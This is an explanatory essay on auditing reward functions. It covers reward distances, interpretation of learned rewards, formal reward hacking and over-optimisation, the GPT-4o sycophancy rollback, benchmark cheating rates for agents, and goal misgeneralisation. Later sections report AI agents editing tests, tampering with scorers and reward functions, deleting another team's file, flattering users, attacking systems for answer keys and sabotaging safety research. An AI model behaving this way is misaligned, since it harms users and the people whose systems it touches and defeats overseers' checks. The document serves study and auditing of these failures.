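A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, and a correlation of −1 gives a distance of 1. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC distance is unaffected by shaping, changes of scale and added constants, none of which should affect the best policy, so the robot's original and potential-based rewards would be at distance 0. In experiments, Gleave and colleagues found that a learned reward's distance from the true one predicted how well policies trained on it would perform, even in new environments.

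Two rewards can be a small EPIC distance apart and still favour opposite behaviour. Suppose one reward is the kettle shop's profit plus a weather term, which is 10,000 on sunny days and −10,000 on rainy ones. A second reward is *minus* the profit plus the same weather term. The shop can't change the weather, so maximising the first reward means making money and maximising the second means losing it. If both kinds of weather and all four results in the kettle table are equally common, the EPIC distance between the rewards is only about 0.006. *STARC* (2023) proves that no distance built like EPIC is sound, meaning that a small distance does not guarantee that a policy trained on the wrong reward will lose little compared with the gap between the best and worst policies.

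*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) raises a different problem with EPIC, which draws states at random and so includes moves that can't happen, such as a jump from the packing table back to the shelf. A neural network that has never seen such a move may give it almost any score.

EPIC also needs a reference for comparison, and when developers have resorted to a reward model, there is usually no correct formula to use. The natural reference for an auditor is an earlier version of the model. If a company retrains a reward model that an authority has already examined, EPIC could help show how much it has changed.

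### Looking inside a learned reward

Without a reference, an auditor has to study the learned reward directly. Jenner and Gleave's method searches through all the rewards that differ from it only by shaping and displays the simplest. When they hid a plain reward (1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere) under random shaping on a ten-by-ten grid, the method recovered something close to the original. But rewards learned from preference comparisons or demonstrations still looked very noisy after simplification. Shaping could not account for this noise, so it was probably a real error in what the network had learned.

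In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) used saliency maps, which show how strongly each part of an input affects the output. They trained a network to reproduce a reward of 1 when a player reaches a goal block and 0 otherwise. The network received images from before and after each move. To apply the true rule, it would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the player was covering it in the second. But the saliency map showed that the output depended almost entirely on the second image. The researchers guessed that the network had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise.

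They tested the guess with images they made by hand. When they removed the goal block, the network gave a reward of almost 1, although the player had reached nothing. When they added a second block and placed the player on one of the two, it gave almost 0. In the Atari game Seaquest, another learned reward depended mainly on the score display.

These rewards were still useful. Michaud and colleagues trained players on the faulty goal reward in a version of the game with two goal blocks, where its outputs were badly wrong, and the players did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. Saliency maps show what affects a reward's outputs, but many changes in those outputs have no effect on behaviour. The fault could matter in a different version of the game. If the game included an object that deleted the goal blocks, this reward would favour heading straight for it.

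Making test images by hand is slow, so Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert automated the idea in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024). Their program takes part of a recorded run, generates an alternative from the same starting point, and shows the average reward of each. In their test environment, a player rescues people from a burning building. A user might see that turning back for the fire extinguisher would have scored higher, and infer that the reward favours fighting the fire.

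To measure how much such pairs reveal, Wehner and colleagues trained a second neural network on 800 of them and had it predict the reward for new runs. Its predictions had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards. That was much better than with randomly generated pairs, but it left much of the variation in reward unexplained. They tested only one learned reward and no human users, so nobody knows whether an auditor would learn more or less than the network did.

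### Reward models for language models

An auditor can learn more from a language model's reward model by having it score a very large number of answers. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had each of ten leading open reward models score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" A token is a word, a piece of a word or a symbol, and each vocabulary contains roughly 128,000 or 256,000 of them.

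The models disagreed widely. One developer had two reward models, one of which put "love" near the top while the other put "freedom" there. The researchers also compared the models' rankings with those of volunteers on a website who had ranked thousands of things, people and ideas. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones, agreement averaged 0.55 between models and 0.29 between models and volunteers.

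Some of the differences would worry an auditor. The volunteers ranked "Black people" about 200th out of more than 7,000 entries, while the models ranked it about 6,600th on average. In one model, "homosexuals" was among the lowest-scoring tokens. Christian and colleagues suggest that training against harmful content is responsible, because the examples that people reject often mention these groups. If so, the models learned from well-meant training data to mark down the groups themselves. The volunteers were not a representative sample, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

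Two other findings make single scores hard to interpret. Common words tended to score higher than rare ones, even though a word's frequency has nothing to do with whether it is a good answer. And when the researchers asked for the *worst* thing ever, the ranking did not simply reverse. Evasive answers such as "depends" scored well on both questions. An auditor who tests only one wording could think a score shows how well a word answers the question, when evasive answers score high in general or that word scores low in general.

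Part of the disagreement between reward models comes from their *base models*, the existing language models that developers usually start from when training a reward model. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "skills", and the Gemma-based models to words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends".

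To find out whether the base model was responsible, the researchers trained their own reward models on Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap between the two narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped closing. With around 100,000 comparisons or more, it largely disappeared. But models built on a third base, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 comparisons. Another team's Llama and Gemma models differed strikingly even after more than 630,000, possibly because that team used a training method designed to preserve more of the base model.

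The auditor also needs to know the base model, and ideally to have a copy. Even if a company handed over every preference comparison it ever collected, two reward models trained on those comparisons but built on different base models could still score answers differently.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. An auditor can still calculate an implied reward from copies saved before and after that training. For a prompt x and a response y, it is, up to a positive scale factor and a constant for each prompt,

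$$r(x,y) = \log \pi_{\text{after}}(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{before}}(y \mid x)$$

where π is the probability that each copy gives to the response. Responses that became more likely have a higher implied reward. The 2026 paper notes a practical problem: the largest differences often come from junk that neither copy would ever produce. Its remedy is to weight each difference by the average of the two probabilities. When the researchers applied this to Gemma and Llama, treating Llama as the "after" copy, "Freedom" came out at the top and "Love" near the bottom. Neither model was trained from the other, so in that case the formula describes a difference between two models and not a reward that anyone used.

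The main weakness of the token method is that real answers are longer than one word, and nobody can score every possible paragraph. For longer answers, the 2025 study used a search program that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. One of the Gemma-based models gave "LOVE" a score of about 4.6 as an answer to what the greatest thing ever is, and 9.0 when the word had two asterisks on each side, the code for bold type.

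## Looking for ways to score well without doing the task

A language model trained on the reward model that nearly doubled its score for "LOVE" in bold type would probably learn to use a lot of bold type. That would be reward hacking, and an auditor could read every line of the training code without seeing it coming. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. They compare the proxy reward used in training with a true reward, which captures what the designer wants. Write J(π) for the expected return of a policy π. The proxy is *hackable* if there are two policies π and π′ such that

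$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') > J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) \quad \text{and} \quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi') < J_{\text{true}}(\pi)$$

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and no amount of training on it can lower the true reward. Whether a proxy is hackable depends on the environment and on which policies are available.

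### A robot with two rooms

Suppose a robot can clean an attic and a kitchen. Its owner cares twice as much about the kitchen, but the proxy reward only counts how many rooms are clean.

| Robot cleans | True return | Proxy return |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Attic | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

The proxy does not distinguish the attic from the kitchen, but it never ranks any two of the four policies in the wrong order, so it is unhackable over this set.

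The same proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random some of the time. If it cleans only the kitchen, and does so on 99% of days, its true return is 1.98 and its proxy return is 0.99. Switching to cleaning only the attic, every day, raises its proxy return to 1 but lowers its true return to 1.

Skalse and colleagues proved that this is almost unavoidable. Over the set of all stochastic policies (policies that may choose actions at random), two rewards can be unhackable only if one is constant, meaning that every policy gets the same return, or if both rank all policies in the same order. Their abstract mentions only the constant case. A proxy that ranks policies in the same order as the true reward is equivalent to it, so a designer who had one would have no proxy problem.

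The two-room robot shows why. Its policy consists of two probabilities, k for cleaning the kitchen and a for cleaning the attic, so each policy is a point in a square. The true return is 2k + a and the proxy return is k + a. Policies with equal true returns lie on a straight line, and so do policies with equal proxy returns, but the two lines have different slopes. Where two such lines cross inside the square, one wedge between them contains policies with a higher proxy return and a lower true return than the policy at the crossing. In larger problems, the coordinates are the *visit counts*, which are the expected number of times a policy takes each action in each situation, with later visits discounted. The return is always a weighted sum of these counts, so the same argument works in any number of dimensions.

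Four separate points can all miss the wedge, so restricting the policies weakens the result. Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite set of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that theorem, which is that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If the robot could choose only how often to clean the kitchen, any reward would rank its policies from least to most cleaning, from most to least, or all equal, so no proxy could fall between the true reward and a constant one.

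By the theorem, a suitable proxy exists, but the company may not be using it. If the house also has a bedroom worth 1.5 and the kitchen is worth 3, counting rooms ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom (2 rooms, true return 2.5) above cleaning the kitchen alone (1 room, true return 3), even with no randomness. Skalse and colleagues show that the impossibility result still holds when policies are restricted to those that are almost deterministic, like the robot that cleans the kitchen on 99% of days, or to those that come close to the best possible score.

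A company could limit its pricing software to a short menu of fixed rules, and an auditor could then compare every pair of rules. This comparison isn't possible for a neural network that gives each price a probability, because it has no such list of rules.

Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is very strict. It counts a loss of any size and pairs of policies that training would never reach. They write that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw and colleagues proposed a looser definition in 2024, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates. It starts from a reference policy and a proxy that correlates with the true reward under that policy. The proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true return than the reference. The two-room proxy is not hackable on this definition, because the best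 policy under it cleans both rooms. This version is usually more useful to an auditor, since the reference can be whatever policy the company was using before.

### Why more optimisation finds more gaps

Suppose the kettle shop's chatbot drafts several replies to each customer and sends the one that a reward model scores highest. Ordinary drafts are spread evenly in quality from 0 to 1, and the reward model scores them correctly. But one draft in 1,000 is worthless and contains a phrase that makes the reward model give it a 2. The more drafts the chatbot writes, the more strongly it optimises for the reward model's score.

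| Drafts per customer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 1.09 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 0.00 |

Every row uses the same reward model. At first, choosing among more drafts improves the replies, and the score is a good guide to their quality. With 30 drafts, the chosen reply contains the trick phrase only about 3% of the time, so someone who checked a few dozen replies could easily miss it. With 10,000 drafts, the chosen reply contains it almost every time.

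Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this effect in 2022, in work that gave over-optimisation its standard curve. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they used one large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained smaller reward models on its verdicts. They then optimised a language model against the smaller ones. The small models' scores kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they optimised by picking the best of many answers, the large model's score closely followed

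$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original language model (it is the square root of a quantity called the KL divergence). The constants α and β depend on the reward model. Quality peaks at d = α/2β, and by d = α/β the whole gain has gone. Larger reward models and more preference data reduced the problem. But fitting the curve takes a judge that is better than the reward model, and in this experiment another neural network filled that role.

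The decline can also be sudden. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments by Pan and colleagues (2022), who built faulty proxies by hand for nine settings and saw reward hacking in five. In some cases the true reward rose along with the proxy, then collapsed as the system learned a qualitatively different way to score. An auditor who tested the system just before the collapse would have found it working well.

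### Thumbs-up as a reward

The best-documented case in a commercial product is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, stoked their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

OpenAI trains ChatGPT's models on several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and it also included newer data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

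A weighted sum of reward signals can start to favor flattery even if the main reward stays the same. Suppose a flattering reply loses 4 points on the main signal and gains 5 from user feedback. Flattery lowers the total score by 1.5 points if feedback has a weight of 0.5, but raises it by 1 point if the weight is 1. Reading the list of signals would not have revealed the problem, because a term for user satisfaction looks sensible.

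OpenAI's tests before launch mostly looked good. It ran its usual offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of test questions, and an A/B test with a small number of users, in which the model did well. None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and launched the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, early usage and user feedback clearly showed that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

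The A/B test's measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that the new reward used. Any auditor should look for this flaw, because if users like being flattered, a sycophantic model will do well on both the test and the reward. The offline tests didn't depend on users' approval, but they didn't cover flattery. The expert testers' unease was therefore the only warning independent of that approval.

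OpenAI called this an early assessment, and its account includes no comparison with a model trained without the new signal, so it is unclear how much the thumbs-up reward contributed. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI gave a simpler explanation, that it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

### Goblins

A year later, OpenAI traced a much more harmless habit to one reward. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar, and staff started checking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked them to include those words in the check. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch.

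With GPT-5.4 the habit got worse, and staff found it concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI then took outputs from training and compared those that mentioned goblins or gremlins with others written for the same task. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets. The habit also appeared in responses without the Nerdy personality, although OpenAI had applied the reward only when that personality was on.

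OpenAI retired the personality, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training by then, so it had the habit too, and OpenAI had to suppress it with an instruction in its coding tool.

An auditor with access to the reward could copy this comparison. It holds the task fixed, so a difference in score is much easier to attribute to the feature being tested. But someone has to suspect the feature first, and nobody would have thought to test whether a personality reward favored goblins before users and staff noticed them.

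### How often agents cheat now

Much of the recent work on reward hacking concerns *agents*, language models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a command line. An agent told to make a program pass its tests can edit the tests instead of fixing the program.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. It gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, adds that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one run, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team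 was still using.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The four models with downloadable weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. The margins of error are wide (1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5), so the order near the top could easily change, but they can't explain the gap between top and bottom. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking them. It sells private evaluations to AI developers, though Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

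These figures describe trained agents. An auditor can't tell from them which rewards produced the difference between 0.8% and 62.8%, and can't identify a fault in a reward function from a cheating rate.

Other tests give quite different rates. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published results for five OpenAI and Anthropic models on cybersecurity tasks. Rates of attempted cheating ranged from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to the Chinese news article *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026). The institute treats its results as lower bounds because its automated transcript monitor may miss some cases.

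*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on another set of cybersecurity tasks. When the prompt included no instruction against cheating, 37.1% of passing runs involved cheating. An earlier audit of the same benchmark by NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of logs. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they come from different models and the first is a share of passing runs, while the second is a share of all logs. NIST also warns that its figures show what its transcript tool detected and shouldn't be taken as absolute claims about any model. A cheating rate is hard to interpret without knowing the tasks, how cheating was defined and how it was detected.

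### What an auditor can do

The most direct approach is to look for exploits by hand, starting with the known kinds. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) uses tasks with built-in shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, working out the answer from nearby metadata, or altering the scoring function. Simple changes to the test environments cut the rate of exploits from about 6.5% to 0.8%, and the agents completed just as many tasks.

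An auditor can also train a test policy on the company's reward, for longer or with a wider search than the company used. Suppose the kettle shop lets its program choose any price, and the simulator (ignoring the rival) estimates sales as

$$\text{units sold} = \tfrac{1}{2}(20 - \text{price})^2$$

An engineer fitted this curve to real sales at prices from €12 to €18, where it works well. If training starts at €15 and changes the price a little at a time, it settles near €13.33, for a reward of about 74. But above €20 the curve rises again, and at €60 the simulator predicts 800 sales and a reward of 40,000. A test policy that tries prices at random will find this almost at once. The profit formula is correct, and so is the company's report that its program behaves sensibly. The fault would become apparent when the company upgraded its training method.

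Any shopkeeper would find those 800 customers implausible, but most exploits are less obvious, so the auditor needs a judgement that doesn't depend on the reward. The usual method is to save copies of the test policy throughout training and have people, or a separate model, rate each copy's behaviour. If the proxy score keeps rising while the ratings level off or fall, the auditor should examine what the policy is doing at that point.

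Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on and checked several ways of detecting cheating against human review. A language model acting as judge was highly effective in clear-cut cases. Adding tests hidden from the agent improved detection only slightly. Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, is more doubtful about judges, human or AI, and plants known exploits in the tasks so that software can automatically detect when an agent uses one.

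An auditor can also plant loopholes to test the search itself. If the auditor's team hides 20 loopholes in a training environment and a second team finds 15, the second team's methods catch roughly three-quarters of loopholes like those. Those methods may do much worse with loopholes that nobody thought of planting.

### Why a clean search is weak evidence

The theorem guarantees that some exploit exists for almost any proxy and any flexible policy, though the exploit may be trivial or unreachable. So a search that finds nothing shows only that it didn't reach an exploit.

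An auditor can use statistics to put a limit on how often a frozen policy cheats. If 300 independent runs contain no cheating, the true rate on those tasks is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. At a rate of 1%, a chatbot with a million conversations a day would still cheat in 10,000 of them. The limit also assumes that the auditor recognises every cheat. In Thaman's tests, the model explicitly justified the exploit in its written reasoning in 72% of the episodes that contained one, so an auditor who read only the reasoning could miss the other 28%.

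The limit also does not carry over to different tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had higher rates on harder versions. It suggests that this happens because safety training suppresses cheating only when the model can solve the task honestly.

Other agents' behaviour can also affect whether an agent cheats. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and the rate reached 94% when the cheat had been accepted. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. An audit that tested one of these agents alone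 could therefore find almost no cheating.

Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before deployment. They also see limits on optimisation as one of the few real defences. An auditor who approves a reward should therefore state how much training the approval covers. If the company later trains ten times as long on the same reward, the extra training may lead to exploits that the first search could not have found.

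## Checking what was learned when the reward was correct

A system can learn the wrong thing even from a reward that has no loopholes. Training applies the reward only in the situations the system visits. Many policies may behave identically in those situations, and so earn the same reward, but behave differently elsewhere. Researchers call this *underdetermination* because the training rewards don't determine which of these policies the system learns.

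Suppose the kettle company trains its program on the plain profit formula, with γ = 0 and no hidden penalty, against a practice rival that charges €15 every day.

| Policy | Daily reward in training (rival at €15) | Daily reward if a rival charges €18 |
|---|---|---|
| Always charge €15 | 120 | 200 |
| Copy the rival's last price | 120 | 160 |

The first policy scores higher under the profit formula when a rival charges €18, but no rival does so in training. The company could therefore end up with the same copying policy that a hidden penalty for undercutting would produce, even though this time its description of the reward is complete.

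With more prices, far more policies fit the same training record. If each shop can charge 15 prices and the program observes both of yesterday's prices, there are 225 possible situations. If training visits only 25 of them, the program could charge any of the 15 prices in each of the other 200, so 15²⁰⁰ policies (a 236-digit number) fit the training record exactly.

If the program stores its values in a table, the entries for situations it never visited keep the starting values an engineer gave them. A neural network applies what it learned to new situations, because the same parameters affect its behaviour in all of them. Which lessons it applies depends on the network's design, the training procedure and the random starting values of its parameters.

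### A coin at the end of every level

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which a player starts at the left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other obstacles. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to play 100,000 levels, all with the coin at the right-hand end. The reward was 10 for reaching the coin and 0 for everything else. When they then moved the coin to random places, the network still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

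This is goal misgeneralisation. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) describe it in *CoinRun* with two rewards. The true reward R is 1 when the player first gets the coin. A second reward R′, which nobody wrote, is 1 when the player first reaches the right-hand end. R and R′ are equal in every training level and differ only in the test levels, so in training a policy that maximises one also maximises the other.

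Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested the trained player on 50,000 levels with the coin moved. It got the coin in 59.13% of them. A script that only moved right, sometimes jumping, got the coin in 55.50%, so the trained player's score is weak evidence of partial success. The researchers think the 3.63-point difference probably comes from the trained player's skill at staying alive. When they watched it play, it ran past the coin and then jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely.

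In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) used a neater control, making the coin invisible. The player's average score hardly changed, which suggests that it had mostly been hitting the coin by accident. Langosco and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that a visible coin had a small effect.

Varying the coin's position in training largely fixes the problem. Langosco and colleagues found a great improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels. Shah and colleagues instead varied its position within the last 20% of every level, and the player learned to find coins anywhere. But these figures don't apply to other tasks. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues trained a mouse to find cheese in the top right-hand corner, and it learned to go to the corner. When they placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner,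 the mouse kept navigating by location until the region was quite large.

In another maze, the player was rewarded for reaching a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time. That choice was consistent with the training reward, which did not distinguish between reaching lines and reaching yellow things, even if the designers cared only about lines.

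What changes can also be much less visible than a coin. Shah and colleagues trained a player to collect apples and protective shields while monsters chased it. The player gained 1 for each apple and lost 1 whenever it was caught. Training games lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was a good habit. In 200-step games, the player destroyed the monsters and then kept collecting useless shields at the expense of apples. Players trained on 100-step games didn't have this problem, even though the reward and rules were the same.

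Shah and colleagues acknowledge that most of these examples were built to show the problem, so the examples provide little evidence of how often it happens in commercial systems.

### Whether a trained system seeks its reward

The CoinRun player earned a reward thousands of times for getting coins, and it still didn't seek them. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2022 that people who expect such a system to seek the reward instead misunderstand what a reward does.

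Turner's argument starts from the update rule. In the simplest *policy-gradient* method, the training procedure changes the network's parameters θ after each action a in situation s:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \, G \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

The last term is the change in parameters that would make the action more likely. The return G and a constant α multiply that change, so a high return strengthens whatever processing led to the action. In CoinRun, that processing might amount to "keep moving right". The procedure would strengthen processing about the reward itself only if such processing already existed in the network and affected its actions.

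Training selects for policies that get high reward, but Turner argues that it selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies the reward, such as reaching the end of the level. This is Turner's answer to the common reply that selecting for high reward should produce policies that seek reward. The usual analogy is evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, although most people care more about food and love than about having as many descendants as possible.

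A gambling machine with two arms is a less speculative example. Suppose the left arm always pays 1 and the right arm pays 0. A small network receives no information and chooses an arm. After training, it chooses left 99% of the time. The owner then switches learning off and swaps the payoffs. The network still chooses left 99% of the time, because it receives no information about the swap. Even if the owner switches learning back on, a reward of 0 makes the update above equal to zero, so the network learns nothing when it chooses left. It can learn only when it tries the right arm, about once in 100 choices.

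But the same training method can also produce a network that follows the reward. Suppose a second network also receives a record of its recent choices and rewards, and the owner swaps the arms many times during training. This network can learn to change arms after a few failures. It will then keep doing this with learning switched off, because it has learned a procedure for finding out which arm gives the reward.

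| System | After the owner swaps the payoffs |
|---|---|
| Frozen network with no information | Keeps choosing the old arm |
| The same network, still learning | Changes slowly |
| Frozen network that receives its recent payoffs, trained on many swaps | Changes after a few failures |
| Planning program that receives the new payoffs | Changes at once |

The last row is the clearest exception to Turner's argument. A planning program predicts the consequences of its possible actions and takes the one with the highest predicted score, so the score still guides its behavior when it is in use. The kettle shop's chatbot is similar because the reward model is part of the product, and the chatbot sends whichever of its drafts scores highest. A pricing program that keeps learning in the market will also change its behavior in response to its profits, though perhaps slowly.

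A network that receives its rewards as an input may still not use them to correct its behaviour. Shah and colleagues describe a player that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order. In training, an expert sometimes showed the way, and the player learned to follow it. At test time, the researchers replaced the expert with a guide that always went to the wrong sphere. The player received its past rewards as an input, so it had the information to notice the mistake, but it kept following the guide and did far worse than a player that moved at random.

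Critics also point out that developers select for reward outside the update rule, by discarding training runs that score badly and redesigning their algorithms until scores improve. A system selected this way will usually earn a high reward in conditions like those its developers tested, whatever it is seeking.

Turner and the critics disagree less than their slogans make it seem. Turner's claim is mainly about what policies trained with methods like the one above come to seek, which is compatible with their scoring well or cheating. A policy can learn to write the expected test answers into its code without computing anything about the reward itself. The critics are right that some systems track reward because of how they work, and that others can learn to. An auditor therefore can't tell from the reward function alone what a system seeks, but can narrow it down considerably by knowing the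 algorithm, the system's inputs and whether it still learns.

Language models complicate Turner's argument because they are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that training could strengthen such ideas. OpenAI uses the term "reward-seeking" for a model that represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. The term applies whether the model values the grader's approval for its own sake or pursues it for some other purpose. OpenAI reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models explicitly reason about what the grader will reward.

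Qi, Wright and colleagues produced a much more severe case in *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker* (2026). They trained a large version of Anthropic's Claude on 80 environments that they knew a model could cheat. In simulated security tests, the resulting model attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key, which it had never done before this training. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function, and its written reasoning showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. In tests with no clear grader, or no way to gain reward by misbehaving, the trained model appeared aligned.

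This is evidence against Turner's prediction that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce systems that mainly seek reward, but it isn't decisive, because the model may have taken the idea from text it had read and not from the rewards alone. These environments also rewarded cheating, so the experiment doesn't show what a correct reward would have produced.

### The same reward, a different language model

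*Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) describes an experiment that came closer to that case by reinforcing only honest answers. Each programming problem came with several test cases, one of which had the wrong expected answer. A correct program would fail that test, so to pass it the model had to cheat by adding a special rule for that one input.

The researchers told GPT-4o-mini to pass the tests even if this took special rules, and it cheated 28% of the time. They generated ten answers to each problem, kept only the honest ones and checked the results by hand, which left 146 examples. Filtering this way is equivalent to rewarding honest answers with 1 and cheating with 0. They then trained two copies of the model on these answers, one with the original instruction in the prompt and one without it.

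The copy trained with the instruction cheated less than before, as expected. The copy trained without it cheated significantly more than the original model on new problems of the same kind, even though its training included no dishonest answers.

The likely explanation is the reasoning that the model wrote before each answer. This reasoning mentioned the test cases in 50% of the honest examples, stated an intention to pass them in 32%, and noted that one was wrong in 20%. Trained without the instruction in the prompt, the copy learned to reason this way without being told to, which sometimes led it to cheat. The researchers also trained other models on the same answers. GPT-4o cheated more afterwards, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had often cheated before, cheated less. But every model cheated more when the researchers left the instruction out of training than when they kept it.

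Turner, who mentored the project, counts the result as a success for the view that reward strengthens the processing that led to it. One commenter objected that the experiment shows only that training on written reasoning makes those words more likely, not that it strengthens the internal process that first produced them. The researchers also hadn't trained a copy of the model on the answers without the reasoning, the obvious way to check their explanation. They tested only programming tasks, and they say this mechanism is almost certainly not why leading models cheat today.

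Both copies learned from the same answers with the same labels, so nobody could have predicted the difference from the reward. An auditor would have had to request the prompts used to generate the answers as well as the prompts used in training.

A changed prompt can also reduce harm. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of models trained on programming environments where cheating was possible, taken from the company's production training. According to Golechha, Black and Bloom in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, the main finding was that models that learned to cheat there also became *emergently misaligned*, meaning that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour led to misbehaviour in unrelated situations. For example, Anthropic's models sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals.

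Anthropic then used a method called inoculation prompting, which added a sentence describing cheating as acceptable to the training prompt. The models still learned to cheat, but they did not develop the wider misbehaviour.

*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) reproduced both results on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The model was trained five times in each condition on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so it could score only by cheating. The inoculation prompt told the model that its only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour in this setting. The final misalignment score combined separate tests in which the model could, for instance, blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that learned to cheat without the prompt scored between 0.25 and 0.36. Models trained with the prompt cheated just as much, but their misalignment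 scores were very similar to those of models that had never learned to cheat.

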